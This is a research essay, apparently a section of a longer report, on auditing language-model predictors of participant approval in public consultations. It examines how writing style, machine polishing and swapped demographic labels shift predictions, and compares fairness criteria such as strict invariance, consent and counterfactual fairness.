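None of these results shows how much a prediction would change if someone rewrote the participant's text. A detailed submission might make the wording of the question less important, because it gives the model more evidence about the answer. Such a submission also usually repeats the same point across the free text, ratings and explanations, so rewording one sentence may matter little. A three-sentence comment on a website provides less evidence and repetition, so rewording either the question or the comment may matter more.

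Sensitivity to how a submission is written could be worse in other ways. Writing style, unlike the wording of a question, differs from person to person, so a model that is sensitive to style will predict differences between people that have nothing to do with their opinions. Style also carries cues about a writer's education, region or first language, which a model may have learned to associate with political views.

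A limited search found no experiment that rewrites participants' own submissions in a different style and measures how their predicted approval changes. In the closest study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each and had a model predict each person's answers to 150 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. A revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

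To separate what people said from how they said it, Park and colleagues replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary written by GPT-4o. Accuracy was 68.7% with the summaries and 69.4% with the transcripts, compared with 60.4% with demographics alone. Participants' phrasing therefore added very little to overall accuracy.

But a summary drops content as well as style, and the interviews contained a lot of redundant content. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview's questions and answers, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. The results could be quite different for short submissions.

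Accuracy can also stay similar when individual predictions change in offsetting ways, so Park and colleagues would also need to report how often the transcript and the summary led to the same answer. Their baseline is the 96% agreement between two identical runs with the transcripts, measured on a subset of 200 participants. Agreement well below that would show that the summary changed predictions about individuals. In the original version of the study, repeated GPT-4o runs gave the same answer only 79% of the time, so the same comparison would have been much noisier.

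### Dialect, fluency, confidence and machine polishing

Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) studied dialect and readability in stance detection in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* Stance detection means deciding whether a text is for or against something. A preference predictor also has to do this before it can estimate approval of a new statement. They gave five older models, including GPT-3.5, real posts about politicians and issues such as abortion and marijuana. They used another model to classify the posts as African American or Standard American English, and measured readability with a formula based on word and sentence length.

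Their main measure compares how often a model recognises a stance in two groups of posts that really express it:

$$\text{EO} = P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid y = 1, a) - P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid y = 1, \bar{a})$$

Here $y = 1$ means that the post expresses the stance, and $\hat{y} = 1$ means that the model detects it. The symbol $a$ stands for one group, such as posts in African American English, and $\bar{a}$ stands for the other. If a model detected support for a politician in 80% of supportive posts in one dialect and 70% in the other, the difference would be 0.1.

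Dubreuil and colleagues report significant stereotypes in their abstract, including a mistaken association of African American English with opposition to Donald Trump and of simple writing with support for marijuana. But they describe the dialect effects as small, and on abortion they found little difference by readability. They also compared different posts by different people. Posts in one dialect may contain more sarcasm or less explicit opinions, so even a clear difference would not prove that the dialect caused it. Testing that would require writing the same post in both dialects, preferably with help from people who speak them.

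*Style over Substance?* (2026) did rewrite the same texts, but they were research papers and the models acted as peer reviewers. The rewrites varied in how confident they sounded and whether they read like a native speaker's writing. In a test that combined both changes on 126 papers, five of the reviewer models significantly preferred the confident, native-sounding version to the hesitant, non-native one, by up to 9.1 to 1. Confidence accounted for most of this preference. The effect of language proficiency was unclear, and the paper acknowledges that its rewrites may have been too weak to reveal one.

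An auditor could copy the design by comparing two rewrites of each submission instead of a rewrite with the original. Both versions then carry the same traces of machine writing, and only the intended difference in style remains. Confidence is harder to use than fluency, because a confident tone may be evidence of stronger approval.

Fluency may also affect the statements a model writes. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that responses tended to mirror the organisation and vocabulary of the user's prompt, although grammatical errors rarely carried over. If a generative query did the same, a group of less fluent participants could get a less organised statement, and people might approve of it less even if it captured their views.

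Machine polishing is more likely to change the opinion itself. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among those without access to one. Existing essays showed similar trends after models edited them.

If polishing makes a submission more neutral, the predicted ratings should change, because the text expresses a weaker opinion. The prediction may fit the polished text and still be wrong about the person. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat "improve the writing" as a harmless paraphrase. Fish and colleagues removed a few participants who had used a language model to write their answers or had made very little effort, but someone who only asks a chatbot to tidy a draft is much harder to spot.

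### Does summarising remove the effect of writing style?

In the survey by Fish and colleagues, each person's free-text answers totalled 57 to 868 words, excluding explanations of ratings. The researchers originally summarised these answers because the full texts of 100 people would not fit into an older version of GPT-4. They suggested that keeping the summaries for GPT-4o might reduce bias from writing style. They did not test this, but a paraphrase experiment could.

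The auditor prepares a polished and an unpolished version of each participant's free text, and reviewers check that both express the same position. The auditor then uses the polished version for a random half of the participants and the unpolished version for the rest, and generates ten statements for the whole group. After swapping the versions, the auditor generates ten more. The discriminative query scores all twenty statements for each participant using the original submissions. For each participant, the auditor takes the average score of the ten statements generated when their text was polished and subtracts the average score of the other ten. The mean of these differences across participants is the advantage of writing well.

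The auditor runs this experiment once with summaries in the generative prompt and once with the full texts. Fish and colleagues generate each statement for at most twenty people, so the full texts would fit easily. If polished writers gain 0.3 points with the full texts and 0.1 points with summaries, the summaries reduce the bias, as Fish and colleagues hoped. Everyone's score depends on the same few statements, so the auditor should repeat the experiment with several random splits.

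Summaries could also give longer submissions more influence. Fish and colleagues group like-minded participants using bullet points drawn at random from all the summaries together. If a long submission produces twenty bullet points and a short one produces five, the long one has four times as much influence on the questions used to group everybody. The auditor should check whether the number of bullet points rises when a rewrite adds words but no content.

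The summarising step does nothing for the discriminative query, which reads each participant's original words. Organisers could give it the summaries instead, but a summary made afresh for each prediction adds variation of its own. Suppose the auditor has two styles of each submission and averages $R$ runs of each, giving $\bar{f}_A$ and $\bar{f}_B$. The variance due to style is then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{style}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{E}\big[(\bar{f}_B - \bar{f}_A)^2\big] - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}$$

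Suppose that, with five runs, the mean squared difference is 0.196 for the original words and 0.12 for summaries, and the run-to-run variances are 0.04 and 0.10. The variance due to style is then 0.09 for the original words and 0.04 for summaries. Summarising would cut the style variance by more than half, but the total variance of a single prediction would rise slightly, from 0.13 to 0.14. The organisers might still prefer summaries, because averaging several runs reduces run-to-run variation, whereas an effect of style would disadvantage the same writers every time.

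## What happens when a participant's demographic label is swapped?

Some prompts state a participant's background in a line such as "Gender: woman" or "Political views: conservative", though writing style can also hint at it. Swapping the label shows how much the prediction depends on that line.

The auditor changes one field everywhere it appears in a participant's full input and leaves the rest alone. The model rates the same statement several times using each version. The auditor averages the ratings for each version and subtracts one average from the other. A second batch of runs on the original input provides the baseline.

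Some participants are relabelled from "man" to "woman" and others from "woman" to "man", so averaging the raw shifts can hide the label's effect. Suppose that labelling someone "woman" instead of "man" raises predicted approval by 0.3 points. In a group of 50 women and 50 men, the swap lowers the women's predictions by 0.3 and raises the men's by 0.3, so the average shift is zero. If the auditor instead subtracts each participant's prediction under "man" from their prediction under "woman", the average is 0.3.

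Any edit to a prompt can shift the output slightly. Changing a field that should not matter, such as the month the person took the survey, shows how large a shift to expect from an edit alone.

### Gender, role and education in a workplace survey

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested label swaps on 37 models. Each model answered a 68-question workplace survey as real Lithuanian employees, working from profiles that listed details such as age, education, job role and years in the organisation. The models saw none of the employees' own answers. The researchers then changed the gender, role or education in each profile, had the models answer again, and calculated how their scores shifted on 12 scales covering work engagement, performance and attitudes to change.

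They compared these shifts with the differences between groups among the 263 real employees who took the survey. The table shows both in standard deviations of the employees' scores, averaged over the 12 scales. The last column gives the paired effect size, which uses a different unit.

| Field swapped | Average shift | Range across models | Real group difference | Paired effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
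| Role (manager or not) | 0.49 | 0.18–0.98 | 0.46 | 1.07 |
| Education (higher or secondary) | 0.33 | 0.14–0.64 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Gender | 0.06 | 0.01–0.15 | Not significant on any scale | 0.17 |

For role and education, the models' answers shifted in the same direction as the real difference more than 99% of the time. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that the models roughly reproduce real group differences and do not exaggerate them on average. But individual results can be much further off. On one performance scale, swapping the role moved Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answers by 1.38 standard deviations, while real managers and non-managers differed by 0.64.

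The human data allow only a weak comparison for two of the three fields, education and gender. Only 15 employees had secondary education, so the standard error of each education difference is at least a quarter of a standard deviation. The sample had about 63 men and 200 women, too few to rule out a real gender difference of 0.2. The data therefore neither support nor rule out the models' shift of 0.06.

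The close match for role is also weaker evidence against exaggeration than it looks. Real managers may differ from other employees in age, experience and sector, and the real difference of 0.46 includes any effects of these differences, whereas the swap changes only the role. A better benchmark would be the conditional group difference, here the difference between managers and non-managers with otherwise similar profiles. If that is well below 0.46, the models exaggerated the effect of role.

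### Why the two effect sizes can disagree

Let $\bar{d}$ be the average shift after a swap. The two effect sizes divide it by different things:

$$d_z = \frac{\bar{d}}{\text{SD of the shifts}}, \qquad \text{shift in human SDs} = \frac{\bar{d}}{\text{SD of real people's scores}}$$

The paired version of Cohen's d, $d_z$, can make a small, uniform shift look large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest $d_z$ of any model for the gender swap, at 0.40, but its answers moved by only 0.10 human standard deviations, less than those of at least one other model.

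Suppose real ratings in a consultation have a standard deviation of 1.5. Swapping the label raises one predictor's ratings by 0.1 points on average, and the change has a standard deviation of 0.05 across participants. For another predictor, the average increase is 0.6 points and the standard deviation is 1.2. The values of $d_z$ are 2 and 0.5, which makes the first predictor look four times as sensitive. But the second predictor is more concerning, because its average shift is 0.4 standard deviations of the real ratings, compared with 0.07 for the first.

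The paired effect size is still useful for detecting whether a label has any effect. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė estimate from repeated runs that noise alone gives an average absolute $d_z$ of about 0.09 with 100 people. This noise floor depends mainly on sample size, since pure noise would give about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.08 for 100 people and 0.025 for 1,000. For gender, 20 of the 37 models had a $d_z$ above 0.15 and seven were below the floor. Many models therefore react to gender consistently but only very slightly.

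### Do models flatten group differences or exaggerate them?

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) had Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, predict how groups defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, had answered US opinion polls. Replacing the whole identity moved the predicted answers towards the new group's real answers by about 0.004 on average, which is less than 2% of the total prediction error of about 0.37. The labels therefore seemed to have little effect.

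Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had two Claude and two Llama models answer survey questions from profiles of real people. One General Social Survey item says it is better if the man works outside the home and the woman takes care of the home and family. On this item, political views seemed to affect the models' answers far too much, explaining 60–69% of the variation, compared with about 10% in real people's answers.

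Some of the contrast comes from the models, since Mistral-7B is much less capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6. But capability alone did not predict the size of the effect. Chen and colleagues found exaggeration in the smallest Llama too, and usually more in Sonnet than in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In Robbani's study, a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions was only slightly more responsive than the base version on the same questions, shifting by 3.9% of its error compared with 3.2% for the base.

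Which attribute is swapped matters more. On those questions, swapping education and income moved the base model by 1.0% of its error, while swapping race and political ideology moved it by 9.2%. Chen and colleagues' gender-role result is about political views, on a question where politics is plainly relevant, and it is one of their most extreme. They calculated this share only for the three of their ten General Social Survey questions whose answers have a natural order. Across those three, the median excess over real people was 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt.

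Even that excess may be partly due to the sample size. Chen and colleagues used about 100 profiles per question but calculated the human figures from thousands of people. With 100 people in seven political categories, the categories would explain about 6% of the variation on average by chance. That could account for much of a typical excess, though not for a figure of 60–69%.

The prompts also differed. Chen and colleagues told the models to predict the answer "Based only on this profile". Robbani gave the identity as context for a question and read the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer letters, so the small shift Robbani found may not hold for answers that a model writes out.

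Above all, the studies measured different quantities. Chen and colleagues used the share of variation that group membership explains, which statisticians call eta-squared:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups} + \text{variance within groups}}$$

This share can be large even when the gap between groups is small, if the model gives nearly everyone in a group the same answer. In the made-up example below, equal numbers of liberals and conservatives rate one statement from 0 to 6.

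| | Liberals' average | Conservatives' average | SD within each group | Share explained by politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Predicted ratings | 5.1 | 4.9 | 0.07 | 67% |

The predictor puts the gap between liberals and conservatives at 0.2, a third of the real gap of 0.6. It also makes politics look nearly seven times as decisive as it is, because it removes almost all the disagreement within each group. An organiser who relied on these predictions would underestimate the gap and overlook the dissenters on each side.

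Robbani's measure would be zero for the same predictor, because it measures how far a swap moves the prediction towards the new group's real answers. Relabelling a conservative as a liberal raises the prediction from 4.9 to 5.1, which is 0.2 further from the liberals' real average of 3.3. Relabelling a liberal as a conservative lowers the prediction from 5.1 to 4.9, which is 0.2 closer to the conservatives' real average of 2.7. The two movements average to zero, although every swap changed the prediction.

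Errors cancel in this way when a model is wrong about both groups in the same direction, and Mistral-7B may well have been. Its average error for groups defined by age and party was 0.300, while using the average real answer of the other groups as the prediction gave an error of 0.133. But Robbani also found signs that the model barely responded to identity. On one question, the real gap between people aged 18–29 and those aged 50–64 was 11 percentage points, but the swap moved the prediction by 1.7.

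Low variation within groups doesn't fully explain Chen and colleagues' results either, because some of the gaps between groups were too large. When asked whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real education groups differed by less than 5 percentage points in the share choosing the upper end of the scale, but in Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers the difference was 74 points. Crainic and colleagues also found partisan gaps about twice the real size.

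Models can flatten some group differences and exaggerate others, and a single predictor can appear to do both. An auditor should report the average shift in rating points alongside the real difference between the groups, and report the spread within each group separately. The spread needs attention when a consultation uses expected ratings, because averaging over a model's probabilities removes some of the variation that individual answers would have.

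### Do labels move predictions towards the group's real answers?

A demographic label could change a prediction by a sensible amount and still make it less accurate. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* by having 23 open-weight models rate each text with and without a demographic profile, then comparing both predictions with ratings from real members of the group. A total of 971 people with known demographics had rated the texts on five-point scales, judging emails for politeness, tweets for intimacy and Reddit comments for offensiveness.

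Profiles helped 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 models trained to follow instructions, which are the kind consultations normally use, profiles helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two.

These averages hide large differences between groups. Without a profile, the instruction-trained models already matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding a label brought the predictions closer to the ratings of White people and men, but further from those of women, Asian people and especially Black people. For offensiveness, telling a model that the rater was Black moved its prediction about 0.30 scale steps further from Black people's ratings. For Black women, the gap grew by about 0.35 steps.

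The label moved the predictions in the right direction. Black raters rated the comments 0.21 steps more offensive than average, and the label raised the predictions by 0.32. A shift 50% too large should still improve a prediction that starts at the overall average. The label made these predictions worse, which suggests that the models were already overestimating offensiveness before they saw it. An auditor who checks only whether a shift has the right direction and roughly the right size would miss this.

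Occhipinti and colleagues added labels rather than swapping them, and the two tests can lead to different conclusions. They report that adding the label "Asian" moves predicted politeness ratings in the wrong direction, raising them by 0.12 steps although Asian raters gave below-average ratings. But adding any racial or gender label raised the predictions, and "White" raised them by 0.20. Replacing "White" with "Asian" would therefore lower the prediction by 0.09, close to the real difference of 0.10.

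The same subtraction works for the other labels. The table gives the difference between real groups and the shift a swap would produce in the instruction-trained models. Both are in scale steps and are calculated from the published averages.

| Swap | Offensiveness: real | Offensiveness: models | Politeness: real | Politeness: models | Intimacy: real | Intimacy: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
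| White to Black | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.12 | −0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| White to Asian | 0.06 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Man to woman | −0.01 | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Swapping the same label can shift predictions correctly on one task and incorrectly on another. Replacing "White" with "Black" shifts them by almost exactly the right amount for intimacy, by 50% too much for offensiveness, and in the wrong direction for politeness. The models also predict that women will find comments more offensive than men do, although the men and women in this sample gave nearly identical ratings. Anyone running a consultation therefore can't assume that the results of testing labels on one topic will hold for the next.

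The evidence for using demographic labels is no stronger on opinion surveys. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) had two small open-weight models answer 31 World Values Survey questions as real US respondents. They compared answers from prompts with up to eight demographic attributes against answers from prompts with none. The attributes brought no clear overall improvement and often made the answers worse. Answers to most questions hardly changed, but distortions were disproportionately large for a few questions and for underrepresented groups. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so some of the small changes may be run-to-run variation.

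Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did find that giving models a full profile instead of none raised a measure of similarity to the human data, by 0.18 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. But this measure compares patterns across a whole sample, such as the spread of answers and the correlations between questions. Without profiles, every simulated employee gets the same prompt. Profiles make them differ from one another, which can improve the score even if the model gets individuals' answers wrong.

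Chen and colleagues compared the models' predictions of individuals' answers with those of a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the General Social Survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time and no model did better. On the World Values Survey, every model was at least 11 percentage points less accurate than the table. An organiser who has only demographic labels would do at least as well with a table of past survey results, if one exists for the topic.

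### The same label in different words

A prompt can convey the same attribute in many ways. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) identified two choices that researchers commonly make. The first is whether to express the attribute in ordinary words ("a Hispanic woman"), as a category and value ("a person of race Hispanic, and gender female") or through a name ("Ms. Garcia"). The second is whether to introduce the person by telling the model that it is this person, by describing someone in the third person, or through an interview in which the person states their gender and race. The study tested all nine combinations on five open-weight models.

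Names and the interview format led to less stereotyped text, opinions closer to those of the real groups, and smaller differences in quality between groups. This may be because an explicit label calls up what people have written about a group, while a name calls up a wider range of text. Names may also be a weaker signal, since not everyone called Garcia is Hispanic. If explicit labels tend to push predictions too far, weakening the signal would improve the results even if the model understood the group no better.

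The groups with the most stereotyped portrayals differed from those that did worst in the rating tasks. When the models described themselves as members of 15 groups, the texts for nonbinary people were the least varied and contained the most words that set them apart from the reference group. Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas also did poorly. All the prompts were in English, but up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial or ethnic group. Lutz and colleagues see this as a version of the stereotype that Hispanic people are permanent foreigners. In a consultation, this would be a particular risk for generative queries that include labels, because the stereotype could end up in a statement written on the group's behalf.

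Changing a profile's layout can change a model's answers even when the words stay nearly the same. When Chen and colleagues rewrote a bulleted profile as a sentence with identical attributes, about 9% of the two Claude models' answers to the General Social Survey questions changed, compared with 1.1% of Sonnet's and 2.6% of Haiku's between repeated runs of the same prompt. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also turned profiles into prose, and the resulting ranking of models by similarity to the human data had a correlation of only 0.51 with the original ranking. Their prose version left out two fields, so the layout may not be the only cause.

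Robbani examined Mistral-7B's internal representations to find out why labels had so little effect. The study compared the distances between the model's representations of different groups with how much the groups' real answers differed. For some pairs of attributes the correlation was as high as 0.63, so the model represented differences in group opinion fairly realistically, but this barely influenced its answers. For groups defined by race and religion, the best correlation was only 0.45, and it fell to 0.16 when the identity was worded differently.

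A predictor that passes a label swap may still have learned a great deal about how groups differ, and a different wording or a new version of the model could cause that knowledge to affect its predictions. The auditor should test the label in the same form as the live prompt uses and repeat the test whenever that form changes. A demographic question added to Fish and colleagues' discriminative query would resemble the interview format, so results for bulleted profiles may not apply.

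### When the model also has the participant's own words

All of these experiments gave the models a profile and little else about the person, whereas a consultation also has the participant's submission. One version of Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's prompt was slightly closer to a consultation because it also described the changes that the employee had reported at work. Adding this description made almost no difference to the similarity score, but it covered the employee's workplace and not their opinions.

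A label probably matters less when the submission already answers the question. If someone writes that abortion should be legal in all cases, labeling them conservative should hardly change the predicted rating of a pro-choice statement. But a model might use the label to interpret an ambiguous sentence. "Some limits are reasonable" could suggest a ban after twelve weeks if the writer is labeled conservative, and a ban after viability if the writer is labeled liberal. The effect of a label may therefore be small on average but large for participants who wrote briefly or vaguely.

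There is good evidence that people's own words and past answers are more informative than demographic labels. Park and colleagues' model was clearly more accurate with interview transcripts than with demographics alone. Occhipinti and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's past ratings or stated values predicted their ratings better than demographic labels did. Neither result shows how much a label still changes a prediction when the model also has the person's own words or past answers.

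An organiser can use the consultation's own data to measure how much the model relies on the label, by repeating the swap with different amounts of text. The prompt contains only the label in the first condition, the label and the participant's three-sentence summary in the second, and the label and the full submission in the third. With 100 participants, five statements, two versions of the label and five runs of each, the three conditions take 15,000 discriminative queries in total. If the average shift falls from 0.6 points to 0.3 and then to 0.05, the submission is replacing the label as the basis for the prediction. If it stays near 0.6, the model is relying on the label despite having better evidence. Whether any remaining shift is acceptable depends on which changes count as justified.

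The auditor should also examine shifts separately for vague and clear submissions, because an average shift of 0.05 points might consist of no shift for 90 participants and a shift of 0.5 points for the 10 with the vaguest submissions. Reviewers who have not seen the predictions can judge how easy it is to tell from each submission what the person would think of each statement.

Political labels produced some of the largest effects in these studies, but they are the hardest to swap in a real consultation. A detailed submission about abortion often reveals the writer's politics, so the new label would contradict the text. Limiting the test to submissions that fit either label avoids this problem but leaves out most of the committed participants. Deleting the label is possible for every submission, but as the politeness ratings show, having any label can shift a prediction. The auditor can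 allow for this by comparing the effect of deleting the label with the effect of deleting a harmless field, such as the month of the survey.

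## When is it right for a prediction to change?

A shift in a prediction is not always a fault, because some changes to the input give the model new information about the participant. Legitimate sensitivity is a change in prediction that such information justifies. An artifact is a change that comes only from the form of the input. If $u$ is the rating a participant would give, $x$ the original input and $x'$ the changed one, the justified shift is

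$$\mathrm{E}[u \mid x'] - \mathrm{E}[u \mid x]$$

When an input changes from $x$ to $x'$, the prediction should change by the difference in average approval between people whose inputs look like $x'$ and people whose inputs look like $x$. If that difference is 0.3 points, a predicted rise of 0.3 is right and a rise of 1.0 is mostly an artifact.

This rule allows too much on its own. Suppose people who misspell "viability" approve of a pro-choice statement 0.2 points less than people who spell it correctly. A forecaster could use that difference, but a participant could reasonably object if a typing error lowered their predicted approval, whereas they could hardly object if the word "probably" did. Organisers who say they represent what people told them therefore need a further condition: participants could recognise the reason for a change as something about their own view. Demographic labels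 are contentious because they can predict approval without expressing what the participant thinks about the topic.

### Replies, revisions and hedges

The order of texts affects their meaning when one revises or answers another. Suppose a participant proposes a limit of twenty weeks, reads other people's comments and then proposes twelve. If an auditor reverses the two proposals, twenty weeks appears to be the final position, and predicted approval of a twelve-week limit should fall. Likewise, "That goes too far" has opposite meanings after a comment demanding a total ban and after one demanding no limits.

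Organisers can put this information into the text by dating each version and quoting the comment that a reply answers. The order then carries no extra information, so the reordering test is valid again. If swapping two dated versions still changes the prediction, the model is probably relying on position rather than the dates. The older version can still be relevant to the prediction, since someone who moved from twenty weeks to twelve might accept fifteen more readily than someone who always wanted twelve.

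A hedge is hard to interpret because "Abortion should probably be legal" could come from someone who is unsure, wants exceptions or is being polite. If the writer is unsure, the prediction should spread over more ratings. Suppose that without the hedge the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a rating of 6 and 0.2 to 5, for an expected rating of 5.8. With the hedge, it might assign 0.5 to 6, 0.2 to 5, 0.2 to 4 and 0.1 to 2, for an expected rating of 5.0. The expected rating should fall in this case, even though 6 is still the most likely rating.

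If the writer wants exceptions, predicted approval should fall for an uncompromising statement and may rise for one that includes exceptions, but it should not change if the writer is only being polite. The rest of the submission can help show which is meant, because someone who also rated the most strongly pro-choice example "exceptionally" probably has few doubts. It can also help show how much a strong word means. Someone who uses "absolutely" in every answer conveys less by it than someone who uses it once, so deleting the word can justify a large shift in the prediction for the second person and none for the first.

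### Should a label affect the prediction?

A label carries information when people who write the same thing still differ in what they approve. For a submission $s$ and a statement $\alpha$, the conditional group difference between groups $a$ and $b$ is

$$\Delta(s, \alpha) = \mathrm{E}[u \mid s, a, \alpha] - \mathrm{E}[u \mid s, b, \alpha]$$

Suppose a participant who ticked "conservative" writes, "Some limits are reasonable, but it's a personal decision." The new statement is that abortion should be legal until the fetus could survive outside the womb. In this made-up example, of the people who would write those words, 70% are liberals, who would rate the statement 4.6 on average, and 30% are conservatives, who would rate it 3.0 on average. The conditional group difference is 1.6 points.

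Under **strict invariance**, the predictor should not use a person's group to reinterpret what they wrote. It gives everyone who wrote these words the same rating, about 4.1, which is the average over both groups. This treats them equally and protects people who disagree with most of their group. If ratings within each group are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1.2, using the label makes the prediction less accurate for about 32% of the conservatives, those whose views are closest to the liberals'. A consultation is a rare chance for those people to be heard, whereas a poll can show what a typical conservative thinks.

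**Calibrated sensitivity** is the view that ignoring an informative label can misrepresent people whose words are ambiguous. The predictor gives this participant a 3.0. On this view, 4.1 mostly reflects what liberals mean by the sentence, so it isn't a neutral reading. It is 1.1 points too high for the average conservative and only 0.5 too low for the average liberal, so the error is larger for the smaller group. Real models also have a default reading. Without a profile, the instruction-trained models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested were on average about 0.19 steps closer to White raters' judgments than to Black raters'. Under calibrated sensitivity, the label should have almost no effect when a submission is unambiguous.

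However, this argument assumes that the predictor shifts by the right amount, and the measured effects of labels give little reason to believe it does. In one example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a Reddit comment that hoped for an end to laws in which men tell women what to do with their bodies. On a scale from 0 to 4, both groups averaged 1.5. Llama 70B predicted about 2.5 without a label, 1.5 for a man and 0.2 for a woman. The men all chose ratings near the middle, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. Eight raters are far too few to establish a group difference, but if these ratings were typical, the label "woman" should have widened the spread of the prediction without changing its average.

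On **the consent view**, participants should decide whether the predictor uses their labels. The prediction for this participant is 3.0 if they agree and 4.1 if they decline. Some people want their background to count, as a nurse might when the topic is hospital policy. Others don't, because they have spent years being told what people like them think. Only the participant knows which applies, and a rule that decides for everyone will wrong one of these groups.

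Consent is difficult to handle properly, because refusing is itself informative. If 80% of the liberals agree and 40% of the conservatives do, conservatives make up 56% of those who decline, and the average rating among people who decline is 3.7. A predictor that learned this pattern would lower the prediction for anyone who refused, which defeats the purpose of asking. The organisers have to treat people who decline as if nobody had asked them for the label, and accept that a prediction of 4.1 will be 0.4 points too high for them on average. Consent also means little if participants can't tell what they are agreeing to, and few people could guess that ticking a box would lower their predicted approval by 1.1 points.

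While the survey is open, asking the participant which limits they have in mind is better than all three. Their answer would probably be more informative than the label, and asking respects their right to speak for themselves. After the survey closes, strict invariance seems the safer default until the organisers can show that the predictor's shifts match real differences on their own topic. They should still report that a strictly invariant predictor may misread people in smaller groups who wrote ambiguously.

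### Counterfactual fairness

A predictor can still respond to a person's group after the label is deleted, because vocabulary, dialect and personal details can reveal it. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) instead proposes that a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group.

Let $A$ be the group, $X$ the person's other observed traits and $U$ the unobserved background factors, which neither $A$ nor $X$ causes. In a consultation, $X$ would be the submission. Write $\hat{Y}_{g}$ for the prediction this person would get if their group were $g$. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every possible prediction $y$ and every other group $a'$,

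$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

Both sides concern the same person, who belongs to group $a$ and has traits $x$. Calculating the right-hand side requires a causal model of how the group affects everything else. The analyst infers $U$ from what is known about the person, sets the group to $a'$, and recalculates every trait that the group affects. So if the group affects how people write, the submission changes along with the label.

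Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer who ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge that group. Kusner and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear version of this case, a predictor that uses only the car's colour is unfair, and that adding race makes it fair because the predictor can then subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race.

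Something similar could happen in a consultation if members of one group express the same opinion more forcefully than others do. Suppose the strength of a person's opinion is $U$ and the forcefulness of their text is $X = U + A$, where $A$ is 1 for the blunt group and 0 for everyone else. Each person's approval of the statement equals $U$. A blunt participant with an opinion strength of 4 therefore writes a text with a forcefulness of 5. The table compares a predictor that uses the text alone with one that also subtracts the label.

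| Predictor | Actual participant | Other group, text rewritten to match | Label swapped, text unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, $X$ | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Text and label, $X - A$ | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The text-only predictor passes the label swap, but it overestimates this participant's approval and is not counterfactually fair. The predictor that uses the label is correct and counterfactually fair, yet its output changes by a full point when the auditor swaps the label. Kusner and colleagues note more generally that a fair predictor's output can differ between two people who have the same observed traits but belong to different groups, because the same traits then imply different background factors. An auditor therefore can't tell from a label swap alone whether a predictor is counterfactually fair.

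Counterfactual fairness suits loans and admissions better than consultations. If discrimination makes members of one group more likely to default on a loan, a lender following the standard can't use that difference, because it results from treatment beyond the borrower's control. But if living as a woman has led some participants to value access to abortion more highly, the standard in its basic form would remove that difference from the prediction too, even though it is part of what those participants think. The standard also makes predictions less accurate. When Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of US law students from a survey of 21,790 people, the typical error rose from 0.873 with all the data to 0.918 with one fair predictor and 0.929 with the other.

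Kusner and colleagues also describe a version that blocks only the causal paths people judge unfair. In a consultation, organisers could allow the path from gender through experience to opinion, and block the path from group membership to how forcefully someone writes. This fits the purpose much better, but the organisers have to decide which paths are unfair. Silva, a co-author of the original paper, accepts in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that such value judgments are necessary. Silva also points out that two causal models can be impossible to distinguish by experiment and still imply different conclusions about whether a predictor is fair. No amount of data from a consultation could settle how a participant would have written as a member of another group.

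### Is the relabelled participant a coherent person?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object that causal models of this kind assume modularity, meaning that an analyst can alter one causal path and leave the others unchanged. For example, a diagram of university admissions might show sex as a cause of the department people apply to. The analyst can then ask how the university would treat women if they applied to the same departments as men, with everything else about sex unchanged.

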